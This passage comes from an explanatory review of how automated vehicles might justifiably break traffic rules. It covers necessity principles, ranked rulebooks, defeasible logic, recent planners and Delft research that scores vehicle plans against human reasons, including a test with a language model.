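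The necessity defence also limits what the vehicle may do. If it swerves into an area its sensors don't cover, nobody can tell whether the harm avoided was greater than the harm risked, and a court may find the manoeuvre negligent. A driver who caused the danger usually loses the defence, but D'Amato and colleagues think the vehicle should ignore this when deciding what to do. If its own mistake has endangered a pedestrian, they want it to cross the line to save her and the court to deal with the mistake afterwards.

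Following the traffic code also serves a democratic purpose. If automated vehicles reliably follow the code, lawmakers can change how they drive by changing it, which they can't do as reliably with human drivers. A developer who thinks a rule restricts mobility without improving safety should raise it with the regulator. This resembles the first option in Recommendation 4, changing the rule, and the public can see it happening.

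### From principles to a planning program

To make the principles usable, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the vehicle. The outermost marks the distance at which another road user's actions may force an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle one, the duty of care envelope, marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. That distance depends on such things as speed, the road surface and whether the other road user is a pedestrian or a car. The innermost, the collision envelope, is at the surface of the vehicle or slightly outside it to allow for sensor error.

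When the program predicts that someone or something will enter the collision envelope, it looks for a path in this order:

1. a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps the proper distance from everyone;
2. a path that avoids the collision and obeys the code, but comes too close to the person or object it is trying not to hit;
3. a path that avoids the collision by breaking the code, keeps the proper distance from everyone else, and ends with the vehicle either driving lawfully again or in a safe state;
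4. if none of these exists, the hardest braking and steering available to soften the collision, still keeping the proper distance from everyone else.

In the main example, a pedestrian steps in front of a vehicle on a road with a double yellow line, too close for it to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns. If another car is coming, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues treat any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the program never has to compare the pedestrian's likely injuries with those of the people in the other car or put a value on anyone's life.

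Whether the vehicle may pass the parked van depends on how the local traffic code is worded. Some codes forbid drivers to cross into the oncoming lane except to avoid a hazard or an obstruction. Under such a code, Principle 2B lets a program treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. Where the code has no such exception, the vehicle has to wait, because it can stop behind the van and no collision is imminent. A vehicle could therefore pass a van in one state and, with the same software, wait behind an identical one across the border. This may frustrate passengers, but a conscientious driver who knew both codes would have to do roughly the same.

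### Reasons that the principles exclude

An explicit rule has presumptive force here, in Schauer's sense, so the vehicle should follow it unless it has a strong enough reason not to, and only an imminent collision is strong enough. Delay is an excluded reason, in Raz's sense, which means the vehicle should not act on it. The vehicle should therefore not cross the double line even after waiting an hour behind the van.

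The principles also exclude reasons that courts have accepted. The Californian judge's remark about bleeding to death comes from *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital. Principle 1 applies only to imminent collisions, so a driverless car carrying the same injured passenger would keep to the speed limit. It also would not mount a pavement to make way for an ambulance unless the local code allowed it. D'Amato and colleagues draw on a broad legal defence but turn only one part of it into instructions, perhaps because a program can predict a collision much more easily than it can judge a medical emergency.

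The ban on coming too close to anyone else can also rule out a manoeuvre that most careful drivers would surely make. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, and the vehicle could miss her by crossing the line and passing an oncoming car with 80 centimetres to spare. If the duty of care envelope at that speed is one metre wide, the program has to reject this path even though it predicts no collision with the oncoming car, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian.

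D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that an envelope based on overly cautious assumptions can deprive a vehicle of ways to avoid a crash. A smaller envelope would save the pedestrian in this example, but it would also let the vehicle pass closer to oncoming cars when its predictions may be wrong. The law requires reasonable care but doesn't specify a distance, so engineers have to choose one, just as they had to choose the weight on the line. D'Amato and colleagues illustrate the principles with diagrams and report no vehicle trials, so it is unclear how often a real planning program would face this choice.

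## Ranking the rules: the rulebook method

D'Amato and colleagues ranked avoiding collisions above the traffic code, and the traffic code above keeping traffic moving. A rulebook extends this kind of ranking to as many rules as its designers want. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues set out the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it for the driverless cars of their employer, nuTonomy. Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

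### Scores and ranks

A rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly a path violates it, and a path that complies fully scores zero. Rules can come from the traffic code, but also from ethics, local custom or passengers' comfort. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess. If the limit is 45 km/h, four seconds at up to 55 km/h would score 4 × 10 = 40, and two seconds at up to 50 km/h would score 2 × 5 = 10. If any speeding scored 1 instead, a car that had to exceed the limit would get the same score however fast it went.

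Unlike a hard constraint, a rulebook doesn't completely forbid any path. All the available paths may be bad, and the car still has to take one.

The designers also decide which rules outrank which others, and may leave some pairs unranked. Let r(x) be the score of path x on rule r. The definition by which paths compare is:

*x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).*

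Path x is at least as good as path y if, wherever x does worse on one rule, it does better on a more important one. Path x beats path y if x is at least as good as y, but y is not at least as good as x. If the rules are ranked in a single list, this works like alphabetical order, and the result depends only on the highest rule on which the two paths differ.

### The parked van under four rankings

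The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery van stands partly in a car's lane, on a road with a double yellow line. The car can wait behind the van, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the line. Squeezing past leaves a gap of 40 centimetres, while crossing the line by 80 centimetres leaves a gap of 1.2 metres. Four rules score the paths:

- no collision: the expected speed of impact;
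- clearance: how many metres the gap falls short of 1 metre;
- stay in lane: how many metres the car goes over the line;
- make progress: how many of the next 10 seconds the car spends at a standstill.

| Path | No collision | Clearance | Stay in lane | Make progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The best path depends on the ranking:

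| Ranking, most important rule first | Best path |
|---|---|
| Collision, clearance, lane, progress | Wait |
| Collision, progress, clearance, lane | Cross the line |
| Collision, progress, lane, clearance | Squeeze past |
| Collision, clearance, then lane and progress unranked | Wait or cross the line |

Under the ranking in the top row, waiting does worse than crossing on progress but better on staying in lane, which ranks higher, so waiting is at least as good as crossing. The reverse is not true, because crossing does worse on staying in lane and no better on collision or clearance, the only rules ranked above staying in lane. Waiting is therefore the better choice.

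Under that ranking, no delay can justify crossing the line, whereas a long enough delay could outweigh the Stanford controller's penalty for crossing it. Delay still matters when two paths are equal on the other rules, so the car does not lose time needlessly. The ranking comes close to making delay an excluded reason, in Raz's sense. The European experts' view that efficiency never justifies breaking a rule amounts to ranking the lane rule above progress. In their own example of an obstacle in the road, Censi and colleagues instead rank getting past it above both clearance and lane keeping.

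They also planned paths for a research car, a Renault Zoe, to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

In the last row of the table, the definition ranks neither waiting nor crossing above the other, but it ranks both above squeezing past. Censi and colleagues see such gaps as an advantage, because the people writing a specification can leave open the choices they do not care about. But the car has to do something, so a developer must complete the ranking, which here means deciding whether to break a traffic rule. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after a public discussion.

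Censi and colleagues prove that ranking a previously unranked pair of rules, or adding a new rule at the bottom, never reverses a comparison that the rulebook has already settled. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the ranking and let manufacturers complete the rest.

### Harm or blame at the top

If a car cannot stop before an obstacle, a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions first requires it to cross a double solid line, as D'Amato and colleagues' principles would. Censi and colleagues also consider a case in which an oncoming vehicle means the car will hit something whichever path it takes.

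They tested this case with their research car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. They gave the planner false information that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, one of them in its lane. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed 9.5² ÷ (2 × 3.5) = 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planned path swerved into the other lane, because the longer route gave the car more distance to brake and so reduced the speed of impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the imaginary vehicle driving on the wrong side.

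A responsible driver might also stay in the lane to avoid hitting somebody who had done nothing wrong. But a ranking by fault can match the manufacturer's legal interests more closely than the driver's reasons. To avoid scraping a parked car, a car with only those two collision rules would accept a violent crash that someone else caused. A rule about harm to people would have to rank above both to prevent this.

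### Comparing a rulebook with people's judgements

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with people's opinions about driving. The researchers, mostly from the driverless-car company Motional, showed 65 online workers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive. All the workers had passed a test with easy pairs and had reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, drawn from 92 situations, and the researchers used these answers to work out which drive in each pair the group as a whole considered better.

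Experts wrote the 14-rule rulebook without seeing the viewers' answers, so the experiment tested whether a ranking that had not been fitted to those answers could predict them. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. For these pairs, the researchers added a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from the answers. They also trained several other models on the answers, using the same 14 scores.

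| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, only the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Rulebook with a decision tree for the rest | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the scores | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median viewer's agreement with the group | 84.1% |

The ranking did about as well as the weighted sum, even though a program had fitted the weights to the answers. The rulebook with the decision tree was right 86.8% of the time on pairs where viewers almost all agreed, but only 57.4% of the time, little better than chance, where they were almost evenly split.

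Overall accuracy can also hide the worst mistakes. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 viewers preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, because its top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although the random forest had the best overall score.

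### Is the crowd a responsible driver?

Helou and colleagues chose viewers for their mileage and their reliability at online tasks, but did not check how well they drove. In one pair of drives, the car changed lanes in only one, to keep its distance from a pedestrian beside the road. All 14 viewers preferred the drive without the lane change, and the researchers concluded that the rule about pedestrians off the road might be too strict. That may be right, but a typical driver might also find the lane change fussy when a responsible driver would approve of it. Viewers did not give reasons, so it is unclear which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend asking for comments in future.

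Viewers may still judge driving by a higher standard than they follow themselves, since they are not late for work and gain nothing from a risky manoeuvre. But they were watching simulations, in which speed and comfort are hard to judge, and the images did not always show clearly whether there had been a collision. The situations also included no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, so the results reveal little about the cyclist scene.

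Even a method that predicted every choice the crowd made would show only that its behaviour matched the crowd's. With the rulebook, unlike the random forest, anyone can see which rule decided each comparison, so an assessor can ask whether a responsible driver would have decided for the same reason.

*ScenicRules* (2026) describes an algorithm that fits a rulebook to people's judgements. It starts with a default ranking and swaps the priorities of groups of rules to bring the ranking closer to the preferences people have expressed. If those people tolerate careless driving, however, the ranking will reflect that.

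### Writing exceptions into the rules

Lawmakers often deal with conflicts by stating a rule and then listing its exceptions. In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, Prakken (2017) studies Dutch traffic law to find out why such law is hard to turn into a program. He considers exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms, changes in the law and the need for common-sense knowledge.

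Vagueness is a particular problem in rules addressed to drivers. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these with the rules for manufacturers. A technical standard for brakes is precise and fairly easy to program, but a car that meets it may still brake at the wrong moment. The driver's duty to take reasonable care covers that moment, and is vague partly so it can apply to situations nobody foresaw. Other rules assume the driver has a human body. The Highway Code tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey, which may be pointless for a car with rear-facing sensors.

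One of the tools that Prakken assesses is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Defeasible deontic logic applies this idea to obligations and permissions. A rule in this logic holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The French law on passing cyclists, simplified, could look like this:

- R1: solid line ⇒ straddling forbidden
- R2: solid line and passing a cycle ⇒ straddling permitted
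- R2 is stronger than R1

If the program's only input is a solid line, R1 applies and the car must stay in its lane. If the input also identifies the slow object ahead as a bicycle, R2 applies too and defeats R1, so the car may straddle the line. A programmer can add further rules, such as an R3 that is stronger than R2 and forbids straddling when an oncoming car is near.

Bhuiyan used this logic to program the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), the evaluation used simulated overtaking scenes, interpreted by experts, to check whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe.

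A car that straddles the line under R2 breaks no rule, whereas in a rulebook it still violates the lane rule. Larger violations score worse, which favors going no further over the line than necessary. Nothing in R1 and R2 has that effect. The three lines above also fail if the car comes up behind a slow road sweeper, because nobody wrote an exception for it.

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, note that researchers often begin with a small part of the traffic code, such as motorway rules, because programming all of it is laborious. McLachlan and colleagues also think that legal reasoning on board the car would take too much computing for split-second decisions, and would instead use it to advise the engineers designing the car.

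### Rankings in recent planners

Exceptions and rankings can work together. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with 12 ranked rules, written in a logic that describes how events unfold over time. One rule requires the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last two seconds. A driver needs a moment to restore a gap that somebody else has closed. Listing an exception for every possible conflict would be "cumbersome and often intractable", so the ranking resolves the conflicts that the exceptions don't cover.

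Their planner turns the ranking into a single number, which ordinary optimisation software can minimise. They illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle and three rules, in the order collision, progress, lane. The planner rounds each violation to a whole number, with a maximum of 1 for collision, 6 for progress and 3 for lane keeping. The total is:

s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | s |
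|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The limits on the scores make this weighted sum work as a strict ranking. The lane score can add at most 3, less than the 4 that one step of progress adds. The progress and lane scores together can add at most 27, less than a collision adds.

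Halder and colleagues compared their planner with the usual method, which optimises one rule at a time from the highest-ranked down, in 1,750 simulated scenarios. The usual method failed to find a path in 51.3% of them and took 4.9 seconds on average in the others. The new planner took 0.38 seconds, which is still longer than the 0.2 seconds between its planning steps. In a simulated left turn at a busy junction, it moved the car aside for an ambulance, brought it back into its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in. The rule about ambulances ranked third and the rule about staying in lane sixth, so the car left its lane because making way for the ambulance mattered more, which is close to the reason a responsible driver would give.

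A planner from Torc Robotics, a driverless-lorry company, is faster but less strict. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort the rules into four tiers and weight violations at 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Because the scores have no upper limit, a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. The planner makes a new plan ten times a second, and each plan usually takes about 28 milliseconds.

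In 150 simulations based on recorded traffic, this planner scored 93.6% for compliance with safety and traffic rules, against 93.7% for a replay of the original human driving. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, the planner's shortfall against the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, so the ranking helped slightly. The planner did worse than the human drivers at keeping to the speed limit and staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the scenes where its path differed most from theirs.

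The planner also records, at every step, which rules it relaxed and by how much. This record would help an assessor check whether the vehicle had broken a rule for an acceptable reason. It shows, for instance, that the planner relaxed its speed-limit rule on 1.6% of steps and its route-following rule on about 17%.

Under a ranking, a breach can seem justified even if the car could have avoided it by acting earlier. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a planner that looks only a short distance ahead obeys the rules until the car is so close to a traffic sign that a violation is inevitable. Choosing the least serious violation at that point will look reasonable, although a careful driver would have slowed down or changed lanes much earlier. An assessor would therefore also have to look at what the car did before the conflict. Other drivers'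 priorities matter too, but *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) notes that modelling such rankings takes so much computation that their use in real-time systems has been limited.

### When a tiny gain outweighs a large loss

Under a strict ranking, the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the higher rule, and 100 and 2 on the lower. The first path wins by 0.001, although it is far worse on the lower rule.

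One pair of videos in *The Reasonable Crowd* shows the same problem on the road. In one, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 viewers preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it put driving on the correct side above clearance. Swapping the two rules would fix this case but create the opposite error, since a car might then move far into the oncoming lane to gain the last centimetre of clearance. A responsible driver crosses the line when the gap would otherwise be dangerously small, which neither order of the two rules can express.

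Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. In the van example, suppose the car ranks progress above clearance and clearance above lane keeping, and ignores the first 20 centimetres of missing clearance. If the van leaves a gap of 85 centimetres, the shortfall is 15 centimetres, so the car stays in its lane. If the gap is 40 centimetres, the shortfall is 60 centimetres, so the car crosses the line. This is much closer to what a careful driver would do. However, the car's behaviour still changes abruptly at a gap of 80 centimetres, and a threshold learned from typical drivers may be too generous.

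Halder and colleagues' planner uses a different kind of threshold. It scores violations in whole numbers, so exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h counts as practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, and exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as much worse. But only perfect compliance scores zero, so the planner still ranks a trajectory that follows a rule above one that slightly violates it, whatever happens on the lower rules. The scores would therefore correct the rulebook's answer about the two videos only if designers also rewrote the rule to allow slight incursions.

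The Torc planner has no thresholds, but it squares each violation, so small ones carry very small penalties. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.01 m/s adds 100,000 × 0.01² = 10 penalty points, while braking 1 m/s² harder than is comfortable adds 100 × 1² = 100. On these two terms alone, the planner would speed slightly to avoid the hard braking. At 0.1 m/s over the limit, the speeding penalty rises to 1,000 points, and the planner would brake. Squaring works like a gradual threshold, but it loses the guarantee that a lower rule can never outweigh a higher one.

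### Reasons missing from the list

A ranking can resolve conflicts only between the rules it contains, so it can miss a relevant consideration just as the Stanford controller's weights can. The Torc planner had no specific term for 12 of the 25 rules in its evaluation, including those on stop signs and yielding at pedestrian crossings. It often scored well on them anyway, in some cases because the situations they cover rarely arose.

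Engineers can add a missing rule once they notice the gap. But the proof that earlier comparisons still hold applies only to rules added at the bottom of the ranking, and a rule about children getting off a school bus belongs near the top. Adding it there could change decisions the engineers had already tested, so they would have to retest them.

The right ranking can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may outrank rules about the road, allowing it to drive against traffic. Designers then need a rule for when to change the ranking, and that rule may have exceptions nobody has foreseen.

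Halder and colleagues recommend requiring approval from a safety operator or an automated checking system before the car follows a plan that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, they recommend that the car carry out a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The German procedure is similar, but only a human can give approval.

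## Overtaking a cyclist: checking a vehicle's plan against human reasons

Halder and colleagues suggest an automated system that approves or refuses a planned breach. Such a system needs a standard for judging the plan. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried using the reasons of the people the manoeuvre affects. Their test case is the car behind the slow cyclist on a road with a solid line. They start from meaningful human control, the theory behind Santoni de Sio's same-reasoning condition.

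### Tracking and tracing

The idea came out of the debate about automated weapons, in which critics feared that a machine might kill unlawfully and leave nobody responsible. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a general theory with two conditions, which George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, summarise:

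- tracking: the system's behaviour must follow the reasons of the relevant people;
- tracing: at least one person must be responsible for what the system does.

A vehicle that stays behind the cyclist for ten minutes tracks the reasons of the policymaker who wanted the line there, but not those of a passenger who is late, and perhaps not those of the cyclist, who may want the car to stop following so closely. Crossing the line would track the passenger's reasons, and perhaps the cyclist's, but not the policymaker's. The tracking condition does not settle which reasons matter most in this scene, so somebody has to decide.

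To illustrate tracing, suppose the vehicle crosses the line and an oncoming motorcyclist has to brake hard. *Meaningful human control*, a white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, names the passenger and a control-centre employee among the people who might be responsible. A passenger reading in the back seat is a poor candidate, and the engineer or manager who approved the conditions for crossing is a better one, provided they understood what the vehicle might do.

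Even a person in the driver's seat may lack meaningful control of the vehicle. Santoni de Sio argues that this was true of the drivers in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018, because they had little real ability to make the system follow their intentions. The vehicles responded more to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had put them on the road.

Neither condition requires the vehicle to have reasons of its own. A thermostat switches on the heating because people want to be warm, although the thermostat itself wants nothing. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with an imaginary coffee machine that selects its own customers and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but the result is still discriminatory. Its designers have to prevent this, and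 they can do so without teaching the machine to reason morally. On this approach, the same-reasoning condition requires the vehicle to track reasons, while people supply any moral understanding.

### What eighteen experts would have the vehicle consider

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated driving, twelve from universities and six from industry, to find out which reasons a vehicle should track. Most worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, in fields such as motion planning, vehicle safety, psychology, ethics and law. The researchers used "reason" to mean a consideration that justifies an action, as opposed to a motive that drives someone to act.

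The interviewers first asked what a vehicle should consider when it plans any manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen categories:

| Category | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Obey traffic law, and log any red light the vehicle runs |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and do not appear threatening |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing to reduce emissions |
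| Fairness and equality | Give pedestrians as much consideration as occupants |
| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Do not stop or yield needlessly |
| User and public acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers will accept |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Follow local customs about who yields |
| Risk minimisation and safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked |
| Human interaction management | Slow down visibly to let a pedestrian cross |
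| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous vehicle control | Monitor the surroundings for the whole journey |
| Control transition | Give the driver good warning before handing over |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not depend on the driver staying alert |

The experts then watched a video based on the Tesla footage. In the description they read, the passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car maintains its speed. The cyclist is riding at half that speed. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is visible.

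When asked what would happen next, some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Several expected the person inside to lose patience, take the wheel and pass. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. The results list six who thought it should overtake. Only one, the only expert with a legal background, said it should stay behind.

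Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking. One feared a risky manoeuvre, while another thought that a car crawling behind a bicycle would disrupt traffic and create other dangers. An expert could also be strict about one rule and flexible about another. One regarded stopping at a red light as a sign of integrity even when there is no hazard, but thought that a car refusing to use an empty opposite lane would look "stupid" to human drivers.

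Suryana and colleagues derive three principles from the interviews:

- safety always has priority;
- where strict obedience would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, as long as this is fully safe;
- obeying the law is the default, but the vehicle may depart from it within careful limits when obedience conflicts with a more important value.

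Allowing comfort or efficiency to justify a breach contradicts Recommendation 4 and has only weak support from the interviews. The scene description mentioned the passenger's meeting, which would have made the experts think about lost time, and the interviewers asked mainly for predictions. The journal version, *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (2026), describes the principles as conceptual and as a guide for future research and design.

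### Turning reasons into scores

The Delft group also wrote a program that supervises a vehicle's planning. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) model three people: a policymaker who wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants to ride safely and comfortably, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. In a driverless vehicle, the "driver" would be a passenger.

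At every time step, the program gives each person a score from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). Each score stays at 1 up to a threshold and then falls exponentially:

- policymaker: 1 in the correct lane, otherwise e^(−0.2 × metres over the line);
- cyclist's safety: 1 if the car is more than 8 metres away, otherwise e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8);
- cyclist's comfort: 1 until the car has spent 5 seconds within 8 metres, then e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 5);
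- driver: 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, then e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 10).

The cyclist's overall score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score. The comfort score and the driver's score also return to 1 whenever the car is outside the stated distance. The distances and times come from research on cyclists and drivers, while the factor 0.2 is adjustable and sets how quickly satisfaction falls. The published formula for the cyclist's safety has a sign error that would make the cyclist's satisfaction rise as the car came closer. The version above corrects it.

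If any score drops below 0.7, the program orders a new plan. Suppose that the car is in its own lane, 10 metres behind the cyclist, and has been within 12 metres for 11 seconds. The policymaker and the cyclist both score 1. The driver's score is:

e^(−0.2 × (11 − 10)) = e^(−0.2) = 0.82

The car therefore continues with its current plan. One second later, the driver's score is e^(−0.4) = 0.67, and the program orders a new one. The table follows the same car as it passes:

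| Moment | Policymaker | Cyclist | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres behind, after 11 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 10 metres behind, after 12 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 metres from the cyclist, 1 metre over the line, after 15 seconds | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Back in lane, 13 metres ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### From a low score to a new path

A planner separate from the scoring looks for the path with the lowest total penalty, which depends on the path's length, smoothness, distance from obstacles and whether it enters areas that traffic rules forbid. Normally the forbidden lane carries about the same penalty as an obstacle, so the planner keeps the car out of it. After a low score, the planner can temporarily reduce the lane's penalty, and a path through that lane may then have the lowest total. A model predictive controller, the type used at Stanford, then drives the car along the chosen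 path.

Suryana and colleagues simulated the car with and without this supervision. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The driver's score fell to almost zero. With supervision, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds and received a new plan at 11.5 seconds. It moved briefly into the other lane, passed the cyclist, returned and reached the goal after 18 seconds, with every score back at 1. The reported time of 11.5 seconds is slightly too early, because under the formula the driver's score cannot fall below 0.7 before 11.8 seconds, but this hardly affects the result.

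During the pass, the cyclist's score in the table above drops to 0.30, far lower than the driver's score that triggered the manoeuvre. Taken literally, the program's rule would require another new plan while the car was beside the bicycle. The cyclist's score stays above 0.7 only if the car is more than 6.2 metres away, so no pass on an ordinary two-lane road could keep the score that high.

Suryana and colleagues accept that a low score only signals a problem with the current plan. The program does not resolve the conflict between the three people, and the researchers leave the choice among new plans to future work. They also concede that thresholds do not capture how a driver judges whether it is safe to pass when a car is approaching or the road is hilly.

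### Choosing between ways to pass

A companion paper goes a step further and compares whole paths. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, average each person's score over a path, multiply it by a weight for that person and add up the results. They then multiply the total by a "balance function", which is 1 if everybody has the same weight and 0 if anybody has a weight of zero:

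total = balance × (weight₁ × policymaker + weight₂ × driver + weight₃ × cyclist)

The test used a road 7 metres wide, with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, the pass with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Changing the weights changed the order.

A responsible driver with an empty lane beside her would not squeeze past the cyclist. Averaging may partly explain the result. A close pass lowers the cyclist's score only for a moment, while a wider one takes the car further over the line and lowers the policymaker's score more. The balance function cannot correct this because it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four totals by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

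### Tests with a language model and with drivers

In the 2026 study *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues gave the cyclist scene to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already surpassed. When they told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle, it stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. They then added the thirteen categories of reasons, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. The model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step. Because it always received the thirteen categories together, it is unclear which of them mattered, and permission to weigh the law against other things may have been enough to change its decision.

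The researchers also varied the scene, with an oncoming car in view, and estimated how each change affected the probability of overtaking. From a baseline of 12%:

- increasing the time to a collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raised it to 74%;
- a car waiting behind raised it to 35%;
- a passenger in a hurry lowered it to 6%;
- a longer time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference.

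The model was right to respond to the oncoming car. Its response to the car behind is more doubtful, since a responsible driver would not overtake towards oncoming traffic to satisfy an impatient driver behind. The effect of the passenger's hurry surprised the researchers, but it fits the European experts' position better than overtaking to save time would.

The length of the model's explanation also had a large effect. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93% of runs when it could write at any length, and in none when the researchers asked for a few sentences. No driver would stay behind a bicycle because an explanation had to be short, so a test for reason-tracking should also vary things that ought to make no difference.

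George and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulator. Each driver sat in a partially automated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to correct it. The more the driver and the automation pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions.

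This suggests that engineers could detect some failures of tracking from steering forces alone, at least in a car with a steering wheel and an attentive driver. Drivers' sense of control was a less reliable guide. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control. All the participants were between 23 and 36 and came from the university's community. The automation followed a fixed path regardless of what anyone wanted, so the experiment did not test the supervision program.

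### Whose reasons count

Suryana (2026) states in the propositions accompanying his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that a vehicle that responds to human reasons needs a way to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Both steps involve choices that people can dispute. The supervision program has no score for an oncoming driver or the people queuing behind the car. The group asked its 18 experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance, but left the analysis of those answers for later.

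The policymaker's score also leaves out most of what a policymaker would care about. Solid lines exist for safety, but the score measures only how far the car is over the line, so it is the same whether the other lane is empty or a lorry is approaching. A score based on the French lawmakers' reasons for letting drivers straddle the line would fall if the car passed too close to the cyclist in order to stay in its lane.

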